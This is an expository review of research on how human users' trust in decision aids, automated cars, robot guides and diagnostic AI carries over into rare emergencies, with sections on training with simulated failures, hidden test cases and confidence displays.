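Much of the concern about rare emergencies rests on the assumption that users carry their trust from routine use into an emergency. On this view, a captain who trusts a diversion adviser's weather display will follow its choice of airport just as readily when an engine fails. A good routine record is weak evidence that the adviser will choose well in an emergency, so the captain may trust it far too much.

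An emergency usually changes several things at once. The captain switches from the adviser's weather display to its ranking of airports. The adviser has to handle an unusual kind of input, such as a damaged aircraft. The stakes rise from a late arrival to the lives of everyone on board. Trust might survive one of these changes but not another, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

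### From one function to another

In 1996 Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. When one function of an automatic component worked badly, operators also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in a separate component. In training experiments in Berlin, however, participants lost trust only in the function that had failed.

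These results are compatible if users who distrust one function of an aid also distrust any other function they think relies on the same mechanism. An operator may reasonably suspect that two functions of one component share a faulty part, whereas detecting a fault and naming its cause seem like separate tasks. But the students whose gauge aid was prone to false alarms also stopped trusting it when it was silent, although they knew it would not miss failures. Knowing how an aid fails is apparently not always enough to limit distrust to the outputs that are unreliable.

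Outside the laboratory, people seem both to judge a device as a whole and to trust it only for particular uses. For *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used health wearables for at least four months. Some judged the whole device by small faults. One interviewee whose device kept disconnecting no longer dared to trust its data fully, and another thought a device was badly made because it felt tight. Interviewees also learned to trust a device only for some functions or situations. One had found the readings accurate while they were running but sometimes strange while they were sitting.

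That person could check the device daily against how their body felt. Users probably learn this kind of specificity only when they get such feedback, and critical cases are too rare to provide much. Bodily sensations can also mislead, as Meng and colleagues point out, so a user might dismiss a correct warning about a heart problem they cannot feel.

### From one kind of input to another

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied trust with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI system. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not know the answers or look them up.

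In the first experiment, one group's system gave five wrong answers with high confidence scores after the tenth question. Its confidence scores were a useful guide on the other 55 questions. This group bet about 5 cents a question on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw the misleading scores. They were still betting less at the end of the game, at least 25 questions after the last misleading score.

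The researchers then divided the questions into trivia and mathematics, labelled each one, and put the confidently wrong answers in only one type. Bets on that type fell by 0.94 cents, and bets on the other type fell by 0.53 cents. Trust therefore fell more than half as much on questions where the system was as good as before.

Some spread is sensible, because the same system answered both types and its mathematical errors could have indicated a general fault. Participants also kept some distinction between the types, but the labels made this unusually easy. A doctor's patients don't arrive labelled as routine or critical, and she may not notice that a case is of a kind her aid handles poorly.

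The experiment measured how far distrust spread from one type of question, where the aid made mistakes, to another. The main worry about emergencies is that trust will spread from cases that went well to a kind of case the user has never seen. Participants saw both types of question throughout, so the experiment can't show how they would have treated a new one. It does suggest that if an aid makes obvious mistakes in routine use, users may also ignore it in the emergencies it handles well.

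### From low stakes to high stakes

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested whether drivers change their behaviour when driving becomes riskier. In a simulator, 40 people could watch videos while an automated system drove them along a motorway. The system steers the car itself, so it is not strictly a decision aid, but the driver still has to decide when to watch the road and when to take over.

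Everyone first drove for about 15 minutes in sunshine with a highly reliable system. They then drove the same route in heavy rain and poor visibility. On this second drive the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers said that half of the drivers' payment depended on how well they drove. (Everyone received the full amount in the end.)

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
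|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time spent looking at the videos | 42% | 27% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Drivers' trust and behaviour both changed between the sunny drive and the rainy one.

However, the experiment changed the car's performance as well as the stakes. Drivers who saw the car swerve would have had reason to trust it less even if nothing had been at risk. The researchers had also told them that each drive used a different version of the system, so they had reason to discount what they had learned on the first drive, unlike a captain who has used the same adviser for years.

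The fixed order of the drives is a smaller problem. Trust in automation tends to grow with use, so the order should have raised trust on the second drive, but Ebinger and colleagues found the opposite. The safest conclusion is that people become more careful when they can see both danger and signs of trouble in the system. In many critical cases they can see neither. A patient with a rare disease may look like any other patient, and the aid's display will look the same as usual.

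On a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about a third whether this happened early or late in the drive. Among participants who experienced the swerves early, trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second one and recovered fully by the end. Ebinger and colleagues interpret the fact that trust closely tracked the car's behaviour as a sign of good calibration.

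The drivers' quick recovery of trust may equally be a sign that they forgot the failures too soon. After the early failures, about 24 of the drive's 33 kilometres were free of trouble. If the fault had still caused swerves at random, at an average of two per 33 kilometres, a clean stretch of that length would have occurred about 24% of the time. The drivers therefore had little evidence that the fault had gone, and nobody had explained it to them. It is also unclear why their trust recovered within minutes when bets in the question game stayed low.

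### Following a robot that had just failed

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) seems to contradict the driving study. In its experiment, a robot first guided each of 26 people when there was no emergency, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, artificial smoke appeared and fire alarms sounded, and all 26 followed the robot.

Computerworld reported that the experiments involved 42 volunteers in total. In some runs, the robot led people to the wrong room and circled there before leaving. In others, it stopped, and a researcher said it had broken down. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor that the team had expected some people to follow the robot, but not everyone (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*).

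In a further study, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people still did not leave safely the way they had come in. Some of them may have waited or hesitated, so the result does not show that most entered the dark room.

The groups were small, and only 13 people had seen the robot perform badly. If one in five such people would refuse to follow it, a group of 13 would still contain no refusals about 5% of the time. But even a refusal rate of one in five would be low for people who had just watched the robot fail.

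The experiment is poor evidence that trust carries over from routine use. People who had seen the robot fail had reason to distrust it, yet they followed it during the fire as readily as those who had seen it work. If their earlier impression had guided them, some of them should have refused. Their behaviour fits the view that the emergency itself largely determined what they did.

They may also have distrusted the robot and followed it anyway. The review *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* finds that people who report less trust in an AI system do not consistently depend on it less. It also finds that few studies measure what people do after a system's performance gets worse.

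Three of the same researchers found a very different result in an online experiment. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people to escape from two virtual mazes under time pressure and let them choose before each maze whether to use a robot guide. A good robot could reach the exit in 30 seconds. One poor robot took a roundabout route of 90 seconds, and another stopped in a corner without an exit. The share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53% after poor guidance, and those who did not trust it mostly chose not to use it.

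The researchers had picked failures that were easy to recognise. In pilot tests, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others watched a robot bump repeatedly into a wall without realising it had failed. A bad experience can reduce trust only if the user recognises it as one, and a diagnostic aid's errors are often harder to recognise than a robot's repeated collisions with a wall.

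### Why drivers and evacuees behaved differently

Time pressure is one possible explanation. Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, suggests that fight-or-flight instincts may influence people's decisions under duress. The drivers had 15 minutes to watch the car in the rain, while the evacuees had to act as the smoke spread. The maze participants also faced time pressure, but they chose whether to use the robot before they started. Perhaps a bad record affects decisions people make calmly in advance much more than those they make during an emergency.

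Drivers and evacuees also had different alternatives. A driver who distrusts the car can take the wheel and drive as they have for years. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, warn that an observer may take a decision as a sign of trust when the person saw no other option. Evacuees who followed the robot had at least one other option, the way they had come in. People usually favour familiar routes, and according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute they sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for a familiar entrance. In the smoke, though, the evacuees may not have thought of going back that way.

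Other people can give users an alternative to an aid's advice. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which participants could follow a robot or join groups of people running towards a different exit. Most followed the crowd. The 26 evacuees might therefore have been less likely to follow their robot in a building full of people. Similarly, a doctor may find it easier to reject an aid's advice if a colleague has already suggested another diagnosis.

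People also see the two machines in different roles. Wagner and colleagues distinguish an operator, who can take control of a system, from an evacuee, who can only choose between the robot's directions and their own intuition. They conclude that people tend to obey a robot, even at some risk to themselves, because they believe it knows more than they do. This trust rests on the machine's purpose, so a few bad performances may hardly affect it. An evacuee who has seen a robot fail to find a meeting room can still assume that its designers programmed it with the locations of the fire exits.

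The robot's physical presence may strengthen this effect. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them over a video link. This would help explain why people rejected a bad robot on a screen but followed one in a corridor. It would also make the evacuation a poor guide to decision aids, most of which are displays.

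Each explanation is plausible, but the experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which matters most. The evacuees also may not have believed the fire was real. Someone who suspects that the smoke is part of an experiment may follow the robot because that seems to be what the experimenter wants. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that data from an unconvincing emergency are of uncertain value, and that physical evacuation experiments are difficult and expensive.

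The user's alternatives and the machine's role suggest where to expect each kind of behaviour. A pilot in cloud who receives a collision advisory has seconds to act and cannot see the other aircraft, and so is in much the same position as the evacuee. A crew choosing a diversion airport is closer to the driver, because it usually has more time and its own knowledge of the airports. If the comparison holds, years of routine use would affect the crew's choice of airport more than the pilot's response to a collision advisory.

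### Good and bad advice on easy and hard cases

Designers need to know what happens when the aid is wrong in a critical case, however much trust users bring from routine use. Researchers at Ohio State University have developed a method for testing this, called Joint Activity Testing. Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that it measures how well people and a machine perform together as cases become more challenging. Testers use the pattern of change to anticipate performance in cases they have not tried.

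The largest published test appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, under the title *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

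Participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency care, AI notes that highlighted relevant data, and the prediction and notes together. They could always see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The algorithm did well on some cases and badly on others, so the researchers could compare the effects of strong, mediocre and poor advice.

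In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If the score measures how far participants' concern separates emergencies from other patients, a loss above 100% means that they were more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies. This fits the researchers' remark that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

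Nurses working alone easily handled some of the cases on which the algorithm struggled. Their strengths should have complemented the algorithm's, but they lost this advantage when they saw a misleading prediction. Morey and colleagues report that the nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. The researchers do not attribute the errors to laziness or to a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

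The notes did not help much either. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the solid red bar that displayed the prediction overwhelmed any effect they had, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction.

This experiment is strong evidence that bad advice can make people perform worse than they would alone. It is weaker evidence about experts, because fewer than 3% of the participants were licensed nurses and most of the students were undergraduates. It also provides little evidence about whether trust carries over from routine use, because ten cases are too few to build the trust that comes from years of use. Participants seem to have followed the misleading predictions without needing a long record of good advice.

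### What average performance hides

A single average would have hidden most of this. Suppose an aid improves performance by 60% when it is right and reduces it by 108% when it is badly wrong (the midpoints of the two ranges), and that all cases count equally. If it is badly wrong in 1% of cases, the average improvement is still about 58%. The average stays positive until the aid is badly wrong in more than a third of cases.

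Judging aids by an average can also lead to choosing the wrong one. The table gives invented results for a nurse who uses two aids on the same 1,000 patients.

| Cases | Number | Right with aid A | Right with aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 810 (90%) | 792 (88%) |
| Difficult | 90 | 72 (80%) | 76 (84%) |
| Critical | 10 | 2 (20%) | 8 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 884 (88.4%) | 876 (87.6%) |

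Aid A has the better average but gets six more of the ten critical cases wrong. The hospital has to select critical cases deliberately and report their results separately to discover this, because a random sample of 100 patients would contain only about one. It also has to test the nurse and the aid together, because the aid's accuracy alone doesn't show whether she will notice its errors.

Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) says the minimum requirements for using AI in safety-critical work include evaluating people and AI together, and testing cases in which the AI performs well, moderately and badly. The second requirement matters most for very good aids, which make so few serious errors that testers who wait for one to occur naturally may never see how users respond.

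The claim that results can extend to untested cases needs more caution. With aid A, the nurse's accuracy drops by 10 percentage points between routine and difficult cases, compared with 4 points for aid B. A tester who had tried only those cases would have some reason to prefer B, but nothing in the first two rows would lead them to expect accuracy with A to fall to 20%. Extending the pattern works only if performance declines smoothly as cases get harder, and testers can't count on that with software. Morey and colleagues themselves say that no testing before deployment can cover every situation an aid will face, and that fixing each failure as testers find it can introduce new ones.

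### After years of routine use

None of these experiments reproduced the most concerning situation, in which someone uses an aid for years without trouble and then faces a real emergency. The betting game took seven minutes on average, and each simulated drive took about 15. The robot failed only minutes before the alarm. The older people with wearables had months of experience, but they described it from memory, and the researchers did not check whether the devices were accurate.

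A short experiment could underestimate or overestimate how much trust carries over to an emergency. Over years of use, trust might become a habit that persists despite rain, smoke and obvious signs of trouble. Users might also learn where an aid is weak, as some wearable owners did.

Comparing experienced users with new ones would not show whether trust carries over from routine use, because experienced users also tend to be better at the job. A hospital could avoid this problem by introducing a new aid one ward at a time, in random order. Once some doctors had used the aid for a month and others for two years, doctors from every ward would work through the same simulated critical cases on the same day, with wrong advice in some cases and right advice in others. If trust builds up in routine use and carries over, the doctors who had used the aid for two years should follow it more often in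 both kinds of case. They would know that no patient was in danger, however, so the experiment would not show what they would do in a real emergency.

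## Training with failures and simulated emergencies

Trainers can provide the critical cases that users seldom meet in routine use. Three methods each correct a different mistake: telling users how an aid fails, letting them experience its failures in a simulator, and letting them see it succeed in simulated emergencies.

Telling users how an aid can fail helps those who don't know that a failure is possible. A pilot who learns that a diversion adviser has no data on same-day airspace closures knows when to doubt its ranking, and has no reason to distrust its weather reports. Experiencing failures in training is meant for users who know the aid can fail but still check it too little. Seeing the aid succeed could help users who trust it too little. A doctor whose sepsis alerts are nearly always false may be slow to act on a true one, and simulated sepsis cases would let her practise acting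 on correct alerts.

Trainers have to explain an aid's successes in simulated emergencies carefully, because the trainers chose the cases. If the aid handles five correctly, trainees learn that it can handle emergencies of that kind, but not how often it does. For that, they still need a reliability figure from proper tests.

### Two missed faults

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing an aid's failures has any effect beyond that of a warning about them. They used an earlier version of the spacecraft life-support task that 88 students later performed in Berlin. Twenty-four engineering students took part, and the researchers excluded one who did not follow instructions. The students learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day, they learned to use an aid that raised an alarm when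 a fault occurred, named the cause and recommended a repair. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should check it.

Ten faults occurred while the students were learning to use the aid. The aid detected all ten for half of the students and missed two for the other half. The second group had to record every fault, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their records after each 20-minute unit, so they could not overlook the misses.

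The students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. When the aid missed a fault, the researchers counted an omission error if the student had not responded before the system reached an extremely critical state.

| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to two misses |
|---|---|---|
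| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first miss | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission errors at the second miss | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The first gap in omission errors is very large, though the groups were tiny. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The warning clearly wasn't enough to prevent these errors, but the experiment can't show whether it helped at all, because every student received it.

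By the second miss, the students who had only been warned were doing about as well as those who had experienced misses in training. One miss during the test had apparently taught them the same lesson. The training therefore seems to have let students experience their first miss in the classroom instead of on the job. That is still a large benefit when critical cases are rare, because the first miss a pilot encounters in service may cause an accident.

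### Wrong diagnoses need their own training

Exposure to misses did not stop students from following the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end. About 74% followed it, with almost no difference between the groups, although the aid had also missed two faults earlier in the test. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who followed it had checked 49%. About a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed.

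The 74% is not a good general estimate. In the later experiment with 88 students, only about 20% of those who had never seen the aid fail followed a wrong diagnosis. With 23 students, the researchers could also have missed a moderate benefit from the training.

Bahner and colleagues describe a companion study that supports the same conclusion. Students in that study met wrong diagnoses during training instead of misses, and they later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning. They did not look at the instruments more often while the aid was silent, although this second finding came from an exploratory analysis.

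Later researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation and tested them a week later. During training, the aid was fully reliable for some people, prone to misses for others, and prone to wrong diagnoses for the rest. Everyone faced both kinds of failure in the test. People who had trained with misses were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. One possible reason is that every diagnosis the aid gave them in training was right, so they learned to watch for problems it missed but to trust any diagnosis it gave. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than misses did.

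Training should include a failure of each function the user depends on, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. Users of a tumour-detection system should see it miss a tumour and also mark healthy tissue. Pilots using a system that ranks diversion airports should see it rank a closed airport first and also omit a weather warning. If there is time for only one failure of a diagnostic aid, it should be a wrong diagnosis, because this misleads more people than a miss does and they are less likely to learn about it from training on misses.

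Training with misses can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. Two of the 11 students who had experienced misses in training still overlooked the next one, but the students without that experience did much worse. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, stating that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which is right if "prevented" means eliminated.

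### Why people overlook what they rarely see

A user who has learned to check an aid may still miss its errors. People miss a larger share of the targets they search for when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

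A doctor who checks a good aid's output is also searching for something rare. The chance that a check reveals an error, which is part of the formula for when a check is worthwhile, probably falls as errors become less common. This is an inference, because the experiments asked people to find targets in images, not an aid's mistakes.

There are two usual explanations for the effect. People stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and they want more evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory can distinguish this reluctance from a loss of ability. Let H be the share of targets a person reports and F the share of target-free images on which they report one anyway. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

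sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

Sensitivity measures how well the person tells targets from everything else, and the criterion measures how reluctant they are to report one.

Suppose a screener finds 90% of weapons and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless bags, which gives her a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. If her criterion rises to 0.64 while her sensitivity stays the same, she finds only 74% of weapons but raises false alarms on 2.7% of harmless bags. Among 1,000 bags, 10 of which contain weapons, she misses 1.6 more weapons on average and searches 72 fewer harmless bags. That would be an improvement if every error mattered equally, but it is harmful if missing a weapon is more than about 45 times as bad as a needless search, which it surely is.

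*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The true effect may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

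The shift was larger in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that no target was present, so people learn not to expect one. Radiologists rarely receive immediate feedback on each scan, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect on their work.

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast cell when the share of these cells fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed much.

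Some of the novices worked with feedback first. When the feedback stopped and blast cells again made up half the images, they remained reluctant to report blast cells throughout the next 120 images. Trainees who practise with a realistic rate of failures and receive feedback on every case may similarly learn not to expect failures and keep that expectation at work.

### Hidden test cases in routine work

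One remedy is to add cases with known answers to a person's normal work, so that targets become less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this in four experiments with students. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. One block had 250 ordinary displays, 25 with a T. Another block added 50 test displays to the same mixture. About half the students saw test displays scattered through the block, all containing a T. The other students did all their test displays together halfway through, and half of those contained a T. After each test display, the computer showed the student where the T was, if there was one.

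Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without a noticeable increase in false alarms. Scattering the test cases worked about as well as grouping them, and it would suit a hospital better because doctors would not have to leave their normal work for a long series of tests.

The second experiment tested whether the benefit spreads to targets that the test cases leave out. The 160 students searched each display for either a T or an O. When every test case contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. They improved slightly at finding a letter that appeared in only 20% of the test cases, and improved most when it appeared in all of them.

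Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that was common in the test cases, but they did not look at more shapes overall. They seem to have learned where to look more than to search longer. In the other three experiments, however, students took slightly longer to decide that a display contained no target, so test cases may sometimes also make people more thorough.

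In the fourth experiment, 81 students worked with or without feedback on the test cases. On average, the detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that was common in the test cases and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other letter, though the second increase could be chance. Students improved even without feedback, so Becker and colleagues think the main cause is that targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because students without it overlooked about 30% of the test targets and could learn nothing from those.

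This advice is consistent with the finding that feedback makes the low-prevalence effect worse. Feedback on every case reminds people how rarely there is anything to find, while feedback on test cases that all contain a target shows them only that there are targets to find.

These results suggest that test cases for an aid, like failures in training, should cover each kind of error. If a hospital's test cases include only missed lung tumours, its doctors may become no better at noticing missed fractures. But real targets are less distinct from each other than a T and an O. In earlier work that Becker and colleagues cite, test cases with some guns and knives helped people find different guns and knives, so an exact match isn't necessary. Nobody knows whether a varied set of errors would teach doctors to look for errors in general.

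The students' targets were also much more common than critical cases usually are. In the first experiment, 10% of the ordinary displays had a target. Adding the test cases raised the share to 25% when they were scattered and to about 17% when they were grouped. If an aid makes a dangerous error in 1 case per 1,000, a hospital would need about 9 test cases per 1,000 real ones to raise the share to 1%, and 110 to raise it to 10%. Nine would be easy to add but may be too few to have much effect, while 110 would give doctors 11% more cases to review.

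### False weapons at airport security

Airport security uses hidden test cases on a large scale. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately shows that it was a test. Authorities use the results mainly to train and monitor screeners. A screener whose monthly score falls below the required standard must take more training.

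According to Becker and colleagues, earlier research found that threat detection improved at airports that had adopted the system compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and because the system's performance data are classified, outside researchers can't easily check how large the benefit is or how it depends on which images are used and how often they appear.

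A hospital could similarly place an old scan in a doctor's queue with a wrong output from a diagnostic aid, then reveal the test as soon as she had made her decision. The software would have to keep false results out of real patients' records. The hospital could also include true alerts for rare diseases, to give the doctor practice in following the aid when it is right.

Testing pilots with false collision advisories in flight would be too dangerous, because a pilot who believed one would climb or descend. Pilots have to encounter them in a simulator, where they know that something is likely to go wrong. Tests hidden in routine work have the advantage that users don't know which case is the test.

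### Does training with failures create distrust?

Trainees who see many failures may learn to expect too many. In the first Berlin experiment, the aid missed two of ten faults during training. If a real aid missed one fault in 1,000, someone who expected it to miss faults as often as in training would trust it far too little. With the uniform prior from the earlier table, two misses in ten give an expected miss rate of 25%. The aid would then have to detect 288 faults in a row before the estimate fell to 1%, which would take 24 years at one fault a month.

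The students who had seen the aid miss faults opened about a third more readings while it was silent. This extra checking helped them when the aid missed a fault, but it may have hurt their performance on their other tasks, for which Bahner and colleagues report no results.

Kunar and colleagues tested the effect of deliberately exaggerating people's own errors, rather than those of an aid. Sixty people without medical training searched mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, the researchers told one group that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms than people who received no feedback. They had become more willing to report a cancer, but their ability to tell which mammograms contained one had not improved.

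When the researchers exaggerated both misses and false alarms in a second experiment, people missed just as many cancers and raised more false alarms. Similarly, exaggerating an aid's failure rate would probably make users reject more of its advice, both wrong and right. Honest encouragement may work better, since people in another experiment missed fewer cancers after the researchers emphasised the task's medical importance.

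Training doesn't have to match the aid's average reliability, because users need to know how reliable it is in critical cases. If an aid is right in 99% of routine cases but only 60% of critical ones, it should fail in about four of ten simulated critical cases. Trainees would then correctly conclude that it often fails in emergencies. The trainer should also include routine cases in which the aid works well, so that trainees learn to tell routine cases from critical ones and don't come to distrust the aid in general.

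The objection is stronger for an aid that is highly reliable in emergencies. If the aid fails in one critical case in 1,000, one failure in a session of ten cases exaggerates the risk a hundredfold. Telling trainees the real rate may help, but people who learn from experience don't always follow the stated odds. When hesitation is also dangerous, as with a collision advisory, trainees should spend most of their simulator time practicing the correct response to good advice. A spoken explanation of the rare failure is probably enough, especially since a pilot with half a minute could do little to check the advisory.

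Training in which the aid always succeeds can leave people poorly prepared for a failure, even when they also receive a warning. The students who only received a warning saw the aid handle all ten training faults, and most of them then overlooked its first miss. The other group saw eight successes and two misses, so the experiment can't show whether the run of successes did harm or the students had just never seen the aid miss a fault.

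There is very little evidence on whether seeing an aid succeed in simulated emergencies can restore users' trust. Researchers could give doctors several weeks of mostly false alerts, then let half of them practise on simulated patients for whom the alerts were true. If the practice works, those doctors should respond faster than the others to the next true alert, without following more false ones. None of the training experiments described here tested this.

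### How many failures, and how often

A few failures may be enough to change how people check. Among the 88 students, the half who met one wrong diagnosis at the start were less likely than the rest to follow one at the end. In the experiment with misses, one miss during the test brought the warned students up to the level of those who had met two in training. But neither experiment compared different numbers of failures, so trainers can't tell whether a third or fourth would help. For now, one or two clear failures of each function seems a sensible start. Trainees also need feedback so that they notice the failures.

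Trainers could begin with frequent failures, then make them rarer until the rate is realistic. This method, called fading, might teach trainees to recognise failures without leaving them with a false idea of how common failures are. In the blood-cell experiment, however, novices who had become reluctant to report abnormal cells did not adjust when those cells became common again and there was no feedback. Trainers may therefore have to tell trainees that the rate is changing. Fading could also bring back the low-prevalence effect, in which case hidden tests would have to continue at work.

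How long the effects of training last is even less certain. The Berlin students took their test on the day they trained with the aid. In the experiment with 45 people, the test came a week later. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the three-hour session, although the kind of failure people had trained with still affected their errors. This slightly eases the concern about lasting distrust, but a week is short compared with the years a pilot may wait for an emergency.

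The small-sample account of experience would predict that users quickly forget training failures. If a user has met two training failures among 1,000 uses and recalls five uses at random before deciding whether to check, the chance that the sample includes a failure is about 1%. For that chance to reach 50%, failures would have to make up about 13% of the uses the user remembers, which is more than any employer could stage.

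But people probably recall some experiences more readily than others. A failure in a realistic simulator is more memorable than an ordinary working day, and people may think first of occasions that resemble the present one. A pilot with a fuel leak might remember a simulated fuel leak from two years ago in which the adviser chose a closed airport. This is a reason to make the simulation closely resemble the emergency, though none of the training experiments tested whether a closer resemblance helps.

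The research gives no basis for choosing a refresher interval of six months over one of two years. An airline could compare intervals by randomly assigning crews to different ones, then giving each crew an unannounced wrong recommendation during a simulator session. Alternatively, an employer can use hidden tests and retrain people when their scores fall, but reliable scores require many cases. A screener whose true detection rate is 80% and who sees 50 test images in a month will often score anywhere from about 70% to 90% by chance. A hospital that inserts five test cases a month would have to combine many months of results before it could tell which doctors needed retraining.

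## Displays that show when an aid can be trusted

A pilot may have forgotten her training by the time an emergency comes, but a display can give her information about the aid right then. It might show how confident the aid is in its advice or how often its warnings are false, or it might leave out the advice and help her weigh the evidence herself.

All these designs are meant to show users, at the moment of decision, whether to trust the aid, which they could not learn from experience. But if the designers based a confidence score on routine cases, the score, like the user's experience, doesn't cover the rare, critical ones.

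### Confidence scores

A user who knows only an aid's overall reliability can't tell which pieces of advice to doubt. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a remedy with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

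Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls related to icing and were better at judging the system's accuracy. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. So a confidence display may still help after users have acted, because a user who knows the advice was doubtful has a reason to keep watching the result.

This is encouraging because the pilots were experienced and the task was realistic. But pilots who fly 28 approaches in an icing experiment expect ice and get used to reading the display, while a pilot who meets severe icing once in a career has neither advantage.

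The display must also accurately reflect the aid's reliability. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggested answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The suggestions came from a script and were right for 10 puzzles. The label was appropriate for eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a correct answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and misleading for seven.

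Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the label correctly indicated whether the suggestion was right, and by 2 points when it did not. Participants who had first answered wrongly usually accepted a correct suggestion labelled high and usually rejected one labelled low. Those who had first answered correctly were more likely to abandon their answer when a wrong suggestion was labelled high.

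Among the 15 puzzles with a high or low confidence label, the label was correct for only eight, hardly better than chance. Participants still rated high-confidence suggestions as more useful than low-confidence ones (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence was justified made little difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

The 20-point gain probably overstates what a good confidence score can do. Advice with a well-calibrated confidence score of 90% is still wrong one time in ten. Fregosi and colleagues counted all such confident errors as miscalibrated, so their favourable result excludes them. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so part of the gain may come from differences between the puzzles.

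### Scores that are accurate only in routine use

Engineers usually check a confidence score by collecting outputs with the same score and counting how many were right. If critical cases are rare, a score can pass this check and still be badly wrong in an emergency. Suppose an aid has given 10,000 outputs with a confidence of 95%, and 9,500 of them were right. The score passes the check even if 20 of those outputs came during emergencies and all 20 were wrong.

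| Cases | Outputs with a score of 95% | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,990 | 9,496 | 95.1% |
| Critical | 10 | 4 | 40% |
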